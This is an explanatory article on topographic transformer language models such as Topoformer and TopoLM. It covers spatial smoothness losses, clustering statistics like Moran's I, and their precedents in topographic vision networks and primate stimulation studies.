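# Topographic Transformer Language Models and Spatial Smoothness Losses

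## Units without positions, and what a two-dimensional sheet adds

In a topographic transformer language model, every internal unit has a fixed place on a two-dimensional sheet, and units that lie close together tend to respond to the same things. The idea comes from neuroscience. Neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, mostly sit near other neurons with similar responses, while the units of an ordinary language model have no location. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) gave units locations by restricting connections inside the model's attention mechanism. *TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) kept the usual connections and added a spatial smoothness loss, a training penalty that is low when neighbouring units have similar activity. TopoNets smooths the weights instead, and Topo-Omni adds a sheet to an existing model.

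Neuroscientists build these models to test explanations of how the brain's language areas get their layout. Interpretability researchers see another use for them. In an ordinary model, one has to examine units singly or in small groups to learn what they do, but a sheet makes meaningful groupings visible, according to *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss university behind TopoLM. If a capability occupied one region of the sheet, an engineer might also be able to remove that region.

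### Attention, the MLP and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Neither layer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step before each layer, one block does this:

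$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

At any depth in a transformer, the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers form a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A late layer can therefore use what any earlier layer contributed.

Attention carries information from one token position to another. To continue "The keys on the table" with "are" rather than "is", the model must carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position of "table". An attention layer has several parallel heads, and each head computes three short vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot products of the current query with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the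 values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

The MLP works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states formally. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector of hidden units, typically four times the width of the residual stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each unit and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width.

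Below, a unit is one coordinate of any of these activation vectors. Topoformer arranges the units of the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention on the sheet, while TopoLM arranges those of the output of every attention layer and every MLP. Each of these outputs in TopoLM has 784 units, which fill a 28 by 28 square.

### Why a unit has no place of its own

Write $w_j$ and $b_j$ for the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, $a_j$ for its outgoing weights, and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear function. The output of the MLP for an input $x$ is then

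$$\sum_{j} a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

This is a sum, so the order of its terms does not matter. If three hidden units have activations 2, 0 and 5, and their outgoing weights to some coordinate are 1, 4 and −1, that coordinate receives 2 + 0 − 5 = −3. Reordering the units does not change the result, provided each keeps its own weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general identity, and Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, trace the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. It also holds for the gated MLPs of recent models. As *Weight Patching* (2026) describes, each hidden unit contributes its activation times its own row of the second matrix, and the layer adds these contributions.

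An MLP with 3,072 hidden units therefore has 3,072 factorial equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out that each MLP in the stack can be reordered independently of the others. Attention has even more freedom. The order of the heads is arbitrary because each adds its output separately, and within a head one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and undo it in the keys without changing the attention weights.

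The residual stream coordinates, which are the ones that matter for TopoLM, can be reordered less freely. Each layer adds its output to the stream coordinate by coordinate, so any reordering has to be the same throughout the model. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that such a reordering doesn't change the function a model computes, and that models using RMSNorm, a common version of the rescaling step, also allow a sign flip on any coordinate. Coordinate 17 of one model can therefore be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. Random relabellings that followed these rules changed the output scores of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and BERT-base, by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Two relabellings that broke the rules changed the scores by 10 and 106.

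In theory, the residual stream's coordinates should not be special directions, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream and compensate in the weight matrices. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from the finding that individual coordinates do carry special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises its updates dimension by dimension. A single coordinate may therefore carry something worth arranging, but it still has no neighbours.

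The role each index takes seems to be an accident of the training run. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from a common base largely keep the base's numbering (96 to 100 per cent in the Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families). Between separately pretrained models such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5 to 3.1 per cent of coordinates had a stable partner.

Before training, a modeller assigns each unit in a layer a position on a two-dimensional grid, which defines a distance between any two units. The task loss measures errors in predicting tokens, so it stays the same when the units are reordered without changing the network's function. A spatial smoothness loss can change, because swapping two units changes which pairs are close together. Among networks that compute the same function, training therefore favours those whose similar units are adjacent. If the spatial loss has a large enough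 weight, training will also change what the units compute.

### Topography in cortex, and the cost of wire

Cortex has this kind of order at several scales. In the primary visual cortex, nearby points in the visual field activate nearby neurons, and the edge orientation that neurons respond to best rotates smoothly around centres known as pinwheels. Further along the visual pathway, patches that respond mainly to faces or to scenes sit inside larger maps. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned people looking at pictures of objects and body parts. They found a gradient in the left hemisphere along which responses to bodies, hands, tools and other graspable objects overlap in turn.

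A neuron's position doesn't by itself affect what a brain computes either. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (2009) says that in its model of cortical columns (small vertical groups of neurons), any spatial arrangement that preserved the connections would do the same information processing. This is the same reordering argument, except that a brain has to make its connections out of tissue.

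More than a century ago, Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that the structure of nerve fibres saves space, time and matter, as *Dendritic and Axonal Wiring Optimization of Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (Anton-Sanchez, Bielza and colleagues, 2016) recounts. The wiring-cost explanation of topography builds on this idea. Neurons with similar responses need more connections with one another, so placing them side by side reduces the total length of wire. *Detecting and Quantifying Topography in Neural Maps* (2014) measures the length of wire needed to join every pair of cells selective for the same or adjacent stimuli. *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space* (2017) cites modelling work in which minimising wire, on the assumption that neurons with very similar tuning connect, produced realistic orientation maps.

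The wiring explanation is plausible but far from settled. *Coordinated Optimization of Visual Cortical Maps (I) Symmetry-based Analysis* (2012) says the functional advantage of two-dimensional maps is unknown, and lists a rival account in which maps compromise between covering all stimuli and varying smoothly. *A compact and realistic cerebral cortical layout* (2012) finds an ordering of whole cortical areas that fits the wiring account, but says a rigorous test needs better data on how densely areas connect.

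Mouse visual cortex has a salt-and-pepper layout, in which neurons with different preferred orientations are mixed together. According to *Visual cortical areas of the mouse* (2015), wiring minimisation predicts that connections in such a layout should ignore orientation, yet experiments in rodents have found neurons that connect preferentially within small subnetworks. This is a difficulty for wiring minimisation but doesn't refute it, because those subnetworks need not follow orientation.

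A transformer has no pressure to keep connections short, because multiplying by a matrix takes the same amount of computation wherever a coordinate stands in the list. Modellers therefore have to impose a substitute, and Rathi and colleagues treat smoothness of responses as an efficiently computable proxy for short wires. If clusters then appear, this supports the view that smoothness and learning from text are together enough to produce them. A model of this kind cannot establish whether pressure to keep wires short is what made the brain's responses smooth.

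### How researchers find language in a brain

The human maps that researchers compare with these models come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It returns one pooled signal per voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons, so fine detail is lost. To make the comparison fair, Rathi and colleagues blur the model's activations in a similar way before computing anything else, a step they call readout sampling. They set units 1 mm apart and use a bell-shaped filter 2 mm wide at half its height, so an adjacent unit counts half as much as the unit at the centre and a diagonal one a quarter as much. Blurring makes neighbours more alike in any map, including a random one, so a clustering score after readout sampling means little unless the non-topographic baseline is blurred the same way.

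The language network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to language than to other input. These areas respond most to sentences and least to strings of non-words. Their response is intermediate for unconnected real words and for "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep normal grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Neuroscientists treat the areas as one network because they have much the same response profile across these conditions. Several fMRI studies have reported smaller clusters within the network that respond more to verbs or more to nouns.

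People's brains differ in anatomy, so the same coordinates may fall inside the language network in one person and outside it in another. Neuroscientists therefore use a functional localizer, which compares each person's responses to two fixed kinds of stimuli, typically sentences and strings of non-words, and selects the areas that respond more to the sentences. Almost the same procedure works on a model. Rathi and colleagues fed TopoLM the 160 sentences and 160 non-word strings of an established human localizer, each twelve words long, and kept the units whose responses to the two sets differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. This method selects units by their responses and doesn't test whether anything depends on them.

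### Selectivity maps, clusters and Moran's I

Selectivity is usually measured with a t-value, the difference between a unit's mean responses to two classes of stimuli divided by the standard error of that difference. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 over 160 sentences and 0.5 over 160 non-word strings, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each set. The standard error is √(1/160 + 1/160), about 0.11, and t is about 3.6. That is clearly significant for a single test, although the unit's responses to the two kinds of text overlap heavily. With only 16 items of each kind, t would be 1.1. A unit can therefore be highly selective even when its mean activity differs little between categories. Binhuraib and colleagues report this pattern for Topoformer, where mean activity patterns stayed very similar across categories that the selectivity test separated strongly.

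A selectivity map shows each unit's t-value at its position on the sheet. A cluster is a group of adjacent units on the map that share a selectivity. To find clusters, Rathi and colleagues start with the most selective unit and keep adding the most selective neighbour until they reach the significance threshold. They then repeat the process with the remaining units, and discard clusters of fewer than ten units.

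To put a number on the clustering of a whole map, they use Moran's I, a statistic from geography:

$$I = \frac{N}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of units, $x_i$ the value at unit $i$, and $\bar{x}$ the mean of the map. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of the weights. The products in the numerator are positive where two neighbours fall on the same side of the mean and negative where they fall on opposite sides. Rathi and colleagues count diagonal neighbours as well as those that share an edge.

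Two small maps show how it works, with + standing for a t-value of +1 and − for −1:

```
Halves        Checkerboard
+ + − −       + − + −
+ + − −       − + − +
+ + − −       + − + −
+ + − −       − + − +
```

A 4 by 4 grid has 12 horizontal, 12 vertical and 18 diagonal pairs of neighbours, 42 in all. Both maps have a mean of 0 and squared values that sum to 16, so I is the number of matching pairs minus the number of opposed pairs, divided by 42. In the map of halves, the only opposed pairs are the 4 horizontal and 6 diagonal pairs that cross the middle line. The other 32 pairs match, so I = (32 − 10)/42 = 22/42, about 0.52. On the checkerboard, all 24 horizontal and vertical pairs are opposed and all 18 diagonal pairs match, so I = (18 − 24)/42 = −6/42, about −0.14.

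Random placement gives an average score of −1/(N − 1), here −0.07, so a perfect checkerboard looks barely different from chance. Without diagonal neighbours, the checkerboard would score −1 and the halves 0.67. The score also depends on the size of the sheet. With diagonal neighbours included, a 28 by 28 sheet split into halves scores 0.94, because a much smaller share of its neighbouring pairs straddles the border. Moran's I is therefore much more informative for comparing maps of the same size under the same definition of a neighbour than as an absolute grade. The input should also be the full map, because setting all non-significant units to zero first creates flat patches that inflate the score.

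### Clustered, meaningful, needed, removable

People discussing topographic models easily confuse four claims that require different evidence: that the units are clustered, that the clusters are meaningful, that some ability causally depends on the clusters, and that someone could remove the ability by removing the clusters.

Comparing Moran's I with a non-topographic baseline is enough to show clustering, but clustering alone is easy to produce. Sorting the hidden units of one MLP in an ordinary trained model by their t-values for verbs against nouns, then laying them out row by row, gives a strongly clustered map. This changes neither what the model computes nor the damage caused by switching off any given set of units. A topographic model achieves something harder, because one layout has to produce clusters for many contrasts, including some that weren't used to build it. But the sorted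 MLP shows that a clustered map doesn't imply anything about what the model depends on.

Whether a cluster is meaningful depends on the stimuli. A patch that responds more to verbs than to nouns may be responding to word length or frequency, so Binhuraib and colleagues matched some of their test sentences for length and predictability. Agreement with brain recordings is another kind of evidence that a cluster is meaningful.

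A unit can respond reliably to verbs even if no later layer uses its output. Testing whether a cluster is causally necessary for an ability requires a lesion study, which switches the cluster off, measures which abilities suffer, and compares the damage with that from switching off the same number of units elsewhere. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering and interpreted the clusters in TopoLM, but ran no lesions on it.

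Removing an ability takes more than a successful lesion. The other abilities have to survive, and brief retraining must not restore the lost one. A cluster can be necessary for an ability and still fail the first condition because other abilities share its units, or the second because other layers retain enough of the relevant information. The second failure is of some concern because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer may be able to supply what a lesion removed. TopoLM also has no single sheet to lesion, since each of its 24 attention and MLP layers has its own.

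For someone who wants to delete a dangerous capability, the first two claims are useful mainly for deciding where to look. A developer might want a model that can help with vaccine research but cannot help make a virus more dangerous. Training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can try to train the refusal away. Deletion would still work against them if the capability depended on the deleted units and a little retraining could not rebuild it. A developer who relies only on a clear map may delete a patch that responds to virology but that the model never needed, leaving the capability in the released model.

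## Spatial losses in vision networks and what had to change for transformers

Topographic language models take most of their methods from models of vision. Neuroscientists have mapped the visual cortex in some detail, which gave modellers specific maps to reproduce. The earliest method arranges features on a sheet after a network has learned them. Later methods encourage spatial organization during training, and TopoLM builds on these.

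### Arranging features after training

A self-organizing map (SOM) starts from a grid of units, each with a preferred input. For every training example, the algorithm finds the unit that responds most strongly and moves its preferred input slightly towards the example. It also moves the preferred inputs of nearby units, by an amount that shrinks with their distance from that unit on the grid. After many examples, neighbouring units have similar preferred inputs.

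Neuroscientists first used such maps to model primary visual cortex (V1), choosing features such as location and edge orientation by hand. More recent versions take their features from a trained network. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024) built one from AlexNet, an early image classifier. They recorded its last layer's responses to 50,000 photographs, reduced them to four dimensions and fitted a 200 by 200 grid to the result.

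Fitting an SOM does not change the network. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) argue in *TopoNets* that it therefore cannot produce any functional benefit of topography, such as more compact representations. The sorted MLP described earlier has the same limitation. An SOM also arranges only one set of features, whereas the brain has several face-selective areas in sequence, each processing the output of the one before.

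### Charging for long connections

Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, tried to get maps from the cost of wire itself. Their Interactive Topographic Network (ITN) passes the output of a pretrained image network through three further layers. These stand for successive parts of inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the visual pathway where face-selective clusters lie. Each layer is a 32 by 32 grid, and training adds a wiring cost to the task loss:

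$$L_w=\sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{W_{ij}^2}{1+W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight between two units and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between them on a sheet of width 1. A weight of 1 between units a tenth of the sheet apart adds a penalty of 0.005. The same weight across half the sheet adds 0.125, or 25 times as much.

After training to recognise 300 categories of faces, objects and scenes, the network had a cluster for each of these three domains, at roughly corresponding places in successive layers. But the wiring cost alone produced only weak maps. Clear maps also required restricting the signs of the weights, most effectively by allowing only positive (excitatory) weights between layers. Under that restriction, neighbouring units that draw on the same few inputs have to respond alike, whereas negative weights would let them respond in opposite ways. A transformer's weights can ordinarily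 take either sign, so short connections alone may not be enough to produce maps in one.

Blauch and colleagues also lesioned the network by switching off a circular region containing 20 per cent of the last layer's units, centred on the peak of selectivity for one domain. Recognition suffered most in that domain, but it also fell significantly in the other two. Switching off the 20 per cent most selective units, wherever they were, gave a similar pattern. The irregular shape of the clusters therefore explains only some of the damage to the other domains, and the network does share units between domains. This suggests that removing one ability cleanly may be difficult even in a model with good maps.

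The ITN's constraints apply only to the last three layers because the earlier ones are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every location in the image, and separate wiring at each location would break that sharing. Blauch and colleagues suggested transformers as one way to avoid the problem.

Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, gave up weight sharing instead, so each location in their All-Topographic Neural Network (All-TNN) can learn its own features. Smooth orientation maps emerged in its first layer and category-selective areas in its last. The first layer also showed cortical magnification, meaning that some parts of the visual field took up a disproportionately large area of the sheet. The model matched people's spatial biases in object recognition better than convolutional models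 did, but nobody had scaled it to ImageNet, the standard set of over a million labelled photographs, by the time Deb and colleagues wrote. Researchers have also obtained maps without a spatial loss by adding lateral connections between nearby units and training the network in the usual way.

### How the TDANN is trained

Lee and colleagues introduced the topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN) in 2020, with a loss that acts on responses rather than wires and applies only to late layers. Margalit and colleagues extended it to nearly the whole of ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers. They proceed as follows:

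1. Train an ordinary ResNet-18 without any spatial loss. Its only purpose is to help choose positions.
2. Give each layer its own sheet, and place every unit according to the part of the image it responds to. The sheet for the layer that stands for V1 covers 13 cm², the area of human V1 that handles the central 7 degrees of vision.
3. Show the network striped patterns. Pick a small neighbourhood at random and swap two of its units, undoing the swap if it makes nearby units less alike. Try 500 swaps, then repeat the procedure for 10,000 neighbourhoods.
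4. Freeze the positions, throw away the trained weights and start again from random ones.
5. Train on ImageNet for 200 passes with the task loss and the spatial loss together.

The third step arranges the units before training, even though training is supposed to produce the maps, because the units share filters. Changing one unit's weights also changes all its copies elsewhere on the sheet, and under most arrangements no set of filters could make every neighbourhood smooth at once.

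To compute the spatial loss, the algorithm takes pairs of units within a neighbourhood. For each pair it calculates $r_i$, the correlation between the two units' responses across images, and $D_i = 1/(d_i+1)$, where $d_i$ is the distance between them. Writing $r$ and $D$ for the lists of these values over all pairs, the losses are

$$SL = 1-\mathrm{corr}(r, D), \qquad L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_{k}\alpha_k\,SL_k$$

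The sum runs over every convolutional layer except the first, and the spatial weight $\alpha_k$ is 0.25 throughout. The task is SimCLR, a self-supervised method in which the network learns, without category labels, to match two altered versions of the same picture.

Lee's earlier loss was the average of $|r_i - D_i|$, which is zero only when every correlation equals its inverse distance. Suppose three pairs lie 1, 3 and 9 mm apart, so that $D$ is 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If their correlations are 0.8, 0.55 and 0.4, each is 0.3 above $D$, so the older loss is 0.3. The newer loss is zero because the correlations fall off with distance exactly as $D$ does. On a small sheet, with pairs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 mm apart, $D$ is 0.91, 0.77 and 0.53, and the network can satisfy the older loss only by making all its units nearly identical. The newer loss depends only on how correlation changes with distance, so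 the same formula works on sheets of any size.

Blauch and colleagues had objected that the TDANN builds in the brain's relation between distance and correlation rather than deriving it from connectivity. Margalit and colleagues partly answered this objection. They estimated the length of fibre needed to connect the most active units in adjacent layers, and found that it fell as the spatial weight rose. This suggests that smoothness within a layer shortens the wiring between layers, at least in this model.

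### Pinwheels and face clusters

For V1, Margalit and colleagues compared the TDANN with recordings from macaques, because no human recordings are fine enough. Their smoothness score measures how much more similar tuning is at nearby locations than at distant ones. It can't be compared with Moran's I, which is a different statistic. The ranges below cover models trained from different random starting points.

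| | Macaque V1 | TDANN | Non-topographic baseline | SOM, hand-chosen features | SOM on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | none | none |
| Smoothness of orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.92 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Smoothness of spatial frequency map | 0.53 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Pinwheels per squared column spacing | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 3.7–4.5 | none |

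The TDANN comes closest overall, though not on every row. It has too few pinwheels, and the spatial loss reduces the share of sharply tuned units, a share that is about right in the baseline. The baseline's map also has some structure, presumably in part because its units were arranged in advance.

The comparison for higher visual cortex used fMRI from eight people who looked at faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects. The TDANN's ninth convolutional layer had about as many category-selective clusters as human ventral temporal cortex (the human counterpart of IT), and they were about the same size. An ITN trained on the same images had more than twice as many. Face and body clusters overlapped as much in the TDANN as in people, but face and place clusters were much further apart. Their overlap score was 0.14 to 0.26 in the TDANN and 0.40 to 0.45 in the brain, where 0.5 means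 no relation. The TDANN also had clusters for objects, which the human maps lack.

Margalit and colleagues chose the spatial weight using these same benchmarks, so some of the agreement comes from tuning. But tuning one weight could not guarantee a fit in two quite different brain areas. The pinwheel count, the number of category clusters and the smoothness of the category maps were all closest to the brain's at a weight of 0.25, while the smoothness of the orientation map was closest at 0.1.

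The training task mattered as much as the form of the loss. When ordinary classification replaced SimCLR at the same spatial weight, the smoothness of the face map fell from 0.44 to 0.09. With Lee's older loss it was 0.13. This is mildly encouraging for language models, since next-token prediction, like SimCLR, is self-supervised.

The spatial loss barely changed how well the network predicted brain activity under the usual method, which fits each recorded response with a weighted sum of many units. The topographic network did better than its baseline only on a stricter test that paired individual units with individual voxels. A topographic model can therefore have far more realistic maps than its baseline and still score about the same on a standard measure of brain alignment.

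### Simulated stimulation and silencing

An electrode or an injected drug affects whatever tissue lies nearby. A model whose units have positions on a sheet can simulate these local effects directly and so make predictions that an ordinary network can't. In *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects*, Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues (2024) simulated electrical stimulation, silencing by light, and silencing by muscimol, a drug that suppresses neurons. They set the strength and spread of each effect from earlier recordings of neurons, without fitting anything to behaviour.

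Four published monkey studies of IT cortex provided the basis for five tests of the topographic model. In one, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) trained two macaques to judge whether a degraded picture, shown for 54 milliseconds, was a face. Stimulating face-selective sites influenced the monkeys' choices, and the size of the effect depended on the site's selectivity and the size of its cluster. The topographic model reproduced the main qualitative finding in all five tests, while a model with randomly arranged IT units did so in one.

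The random layout fails because a local disturbance there affects a mixture of unrelated units. This confirms that a realistic map helps predict the effects of local interventions. It is much weaker evidence on whether the spatial loss changes what the network depends on, because an experimenter could identify the face units in an ordinary network from their responses and silence them one by one.

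Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, made predictions first and then tested them. They implanted grids of electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques and recorded responses to 4,000 computer-generated images. They slid a simulated 64-electrode grid over the sheet of a trained TDANN until its responses best matched the recordings, which gave every real electrode a counterpart in the model. Their simulated current changes the activity of a unit at distance $d$ from the electrode by

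$$\Delta r(d)=\min(r_{\text{base}}+\gamma f,\; r_{\max})\,e^{-d/\lambda(I)}$$

The baseline rate $r_{\text{base}}$ is 30 spikes a second, $f$ is the pulse frequency, $\gamma$ converts pulses to spikes, and the maximum $r_{\max}$ is 200. The spread $\lambda$ grows with the current $I$.

For each candidate site, they generated seven images that varied gradually in the feature the site responded to, and simulated how stimulating the site would shift choices between two alternatives. They then tested the most promising combinations of site and images in the monkeys, mixing stimulated trials with sham ones. Predicted and observed shifts correlated at 0.53 (p = 0.0012), so the model accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation between sites. It also tended to overestimate the size of the effect.

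This is the best evidence so far that a topographic model's layout corresponds to something in a brain that one can act on. Mehrer and colleagues also found that a matched network without the spatial loss predicted the recordings from one monkey's IT cortex about as well as the topographic one. The topography is useful here because it links a physical electrode to a group of units, and a language model has no comparable electrode.

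### From images to tokens

Rathi and colleagues kept the TDANN's loss almost unchanged when they built TopoLM, but much of the rest of the TDANN's design had no equivalent in language. Each convolutional unit responds to a particular part of the image, and the TDANN uses that location to place the unit on its sheet. A transformer applies the same units to every token, so no unit corresponds to a particular part of the sentence. Rathi and colleagues therefore assign positions at random. Distance on TopoLM's sheets can reflect only what units respond to, whereas distance on a TDANN sheet partly reflects where in the image that input appears.

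This loss of information also simplifies training. A convolutional filter has copies all over the TDANN's sheet, which is why Margalit and colleagues had to arrange the units beforehand. A transformer unit has one position however many tokens it processes, so changing it to agree more with its neighbours doesn't disturb anything elsewhere on the same sheet.

The physical scale is harder to replace. Margalit and colleagues based the size of each sheet on measurements of human cortex and the size of each neighbourhood on the reach of lateral connections in macaques, and their layers can hold hundreds of thousands of units. TopoLM's layers are far smaller, and its neighbourhood size was chosen by trial. The millimetres assigned to its sheets are a convention used to imitate fMRI.

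The residual stream caused another problem because all layers share its coordinates. If coordinate 17 had the same position on every sheet, a smooth pattern in one layer would also be smooth in the next, and the network could satisfy the spatial loss everywhere by passing one pattern along. Rathi and colleagues found that this happened, so they now shuffle the positions separately for each layer, which scrambles any pattern copied from one sheet to the next. They also compute the loss on each layer's output before it joins the stream. The TDANN's ResNet-18 has residual connections too, but its layers differ in size and each has its own arrangement of units.

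Shuffling makes it harder to find a capability on the sheet. In the ITN, a face cluster in one layer sits roughly above the face cluster in the layer before, but in TopoLM, the position of a verb cluster in one layer doesn't help locate one in another.

There is also much less to test a map against in language. Researchers have measured V1's orientation maps in several species, down to the density of pinwheels. The layers of a vision network correspond loosely to successive visual areas, but the areas of the brain's language network all respond in much the same way, so there is no obvious order for matching them to a transformer's layers. No animal has a language network to record from or stimulate, and the finer-scale evidence is mostly the fMRI reports of verb and noun clusters.

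Detailed brain maps matter because they can show where a model is wrong. Topographic vision networks reproduce the organisation of ventral visual cortex by animacy and shape, but in a doctoral thesis Cortinovis reports that they consistently fail to reproduce the action-based organisation of lateral visual cortex. This failure was detectable because Cortinovis and colleagues had mapped that organisation in people. Researchers have so far run few tests of this kind on language models with clear verb and noun clusters.

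## Topoformer and local connections inside attention

Topoformer was the first topographic transformer language model. Binhuraib and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2024 and posted a preprint in October 2025. It has no spatial loss, so training minimises only errors on the language task. The maps come from two changes to the connections within attention, one between the queries and the keys and one after the values. This approach derives from vision models with local connections such as the ITN, whose first author, Nicholas Blauch, also worked on Topoformer.

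### Spatial querying

In ordinary attention, the score between two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key. Unit 5 of the query multiplies unit 5 of the key, unit 6 multiplies unit 6, and units with different numbers never meet. Spatial querying places the query units and the key units on matching square grids and lets each key unit meet a whole neighbourhood of query units. It does this by inserting a matrix $M$ of zeros and ones between them:

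$$\text{ordinary score}=\sum_i q_i k_i, \qquad \text{Topoformer score}=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i q_i M_{ij}\Big)k_j$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is 1 if query unit $i$ lies within a set radius of key unit $j$'s position, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. $M$ is fixed during training, although Binhuraib and colleagues suggest a learnable version for future work.

The maps of halves and checkerboard used earlier to explain Moran's I also show what $M$ does. Treat each map as the activations of 16 query units, with values of +1 and −1, and let each pool contain a unit and all its neighbours, including diagonal ones. The key units then receive these sums:

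```
Halves, pooled        Checkerboard, pooled
 4   2  −2  −4         0   0   0   0
 6   3  −3  −6         0   1  −1   0
 6   3  −3  −6         0  −1   1   0
 4   2  −2  −4         0   0   0   0
```

Suppose the key has the same pattern as the query. Ordinary attention gives both maps a score of 16, because all 16 products equal 1. With pooling, the halves score 60 and the checkerboard scores 4. The pooled score is 16 plus twice the difference between the number of matching neighbour pairs and the number of opposed pairs. That difference, which also went into Moran's I, is 22 for the halves and −6 for the checkerboard. A query that varies smoothly across the grid therefore influences attention much more than a jagged one with activations of the same size.

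This doesn't rule out jagged queries. In the 4 by 4 example, $M$ is invertible, so a network could learn query weights that cancel it exactly and then compute whatever an ordinary head computes, with the same task loss. A spatial smoothness loss would penalise jagged queries directly, but Topoformer has no such term. The pressure towards smooth queries presumably comes from the course of training. Gradient descent can quickly use the patterns that $M$ amplifies, while restoring the ones it suppresses takes much larger weights. The larger Topoformer was also trained with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, which would add to this pressure.

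Binhuraib and colleagues varied the pool size in a small model and found that larger pools produced weaker maps in the keys. Accuracy also fell steadily as the pools grew, with pool size explaining 86 per cent of the variation. They suggest that summing over a large neighbourhood destroys information, which makes it hard for the model to learn anything worth arranging. Very small pools were enough to produce clear maps.

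### Spatial reweighting, and why there is only one head

Spatial querying does not encourage the values to become spatially organized. In an ordinary attention head, the output matrix connects every value unit to every output unit. Spatial reweighting removes the long-range connections, so each output unit receives input only from value units near its own position.

Nearby outputs then share most of their inputs. With 3 by 3 pools, two adjacent output units away from the edge of the grid share six of their nine inputs, and two units three steps apart in a row share none. If the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, and all the weights are equal, the adjacent outputs will correlate at 6/9, or 0.67. But if the weights have random signs, a shared input is as likely to move the two outputs in opposite directions as in the same direction, and the expected correlation is zero.

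This is probably why the signs of the weights matter so much in practice. In preliminary experiments, Binhuraib and colleagues needed large positive weights to get full topographic organization. They take the usual random starting weights, multiply them by ten and drop the minus signs. A short conference paper by Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2024), *Brain-like functional organization in Topographic Transformer models of language processing*, describes the weights as strictly positive. The ITN also depended on positive weights for clear maps, so short connections seem to need them in both vision and language.

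Binhuraib and colleagues give each layer of Topoformer a single attention head that fills the whole sheet. With several heads, each could have a smooth map inside it, but the order of heads is arbitrary, so a position in one head would have no relation to the same position in the next. Topoformer still keeps the output matrix that normally combines heads.

That choice is restrictive. In *Cramming*, Geiping and Goldstein (2022) developed a recipe for training a language model on one graphics card in one day, which Binhuraib and colleagues later followed for their larger model. Geiping and Goldstein found that using fewer attention heads made training faster but lowered performance after fine-tuning, so they kept all 12.

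### From film reviews to a 16-layer BERT

The smallest Topoformer has one layer and classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Its 400 units fill a 20 by 20 grid. Binhuraib and colleagues trained one version with spatial querying alone, which reached an accuracy of 0.81, and another with both mechanisms, which reached 0.75. An ordinary model reached 0.83.

Spatial querying acts on the queries and keys. Used alone, it produced smooth regions of units that preferred positive reviews and units that preferred negative ones in the queries and keys, but not in the values or attention outputs. Adding spatial reweighting, which acts on the values and outputs, produced such regions there as well.

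They also looked for spatial order without choosing a contrast in advance. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns across units that account for most of the variation in their activity. In the queries and keys, the weights of the two largest components varied smoothly over the sheet. The second component lined up with the units' preference for positive or negative reviews, which the model had to distinguish for its task.

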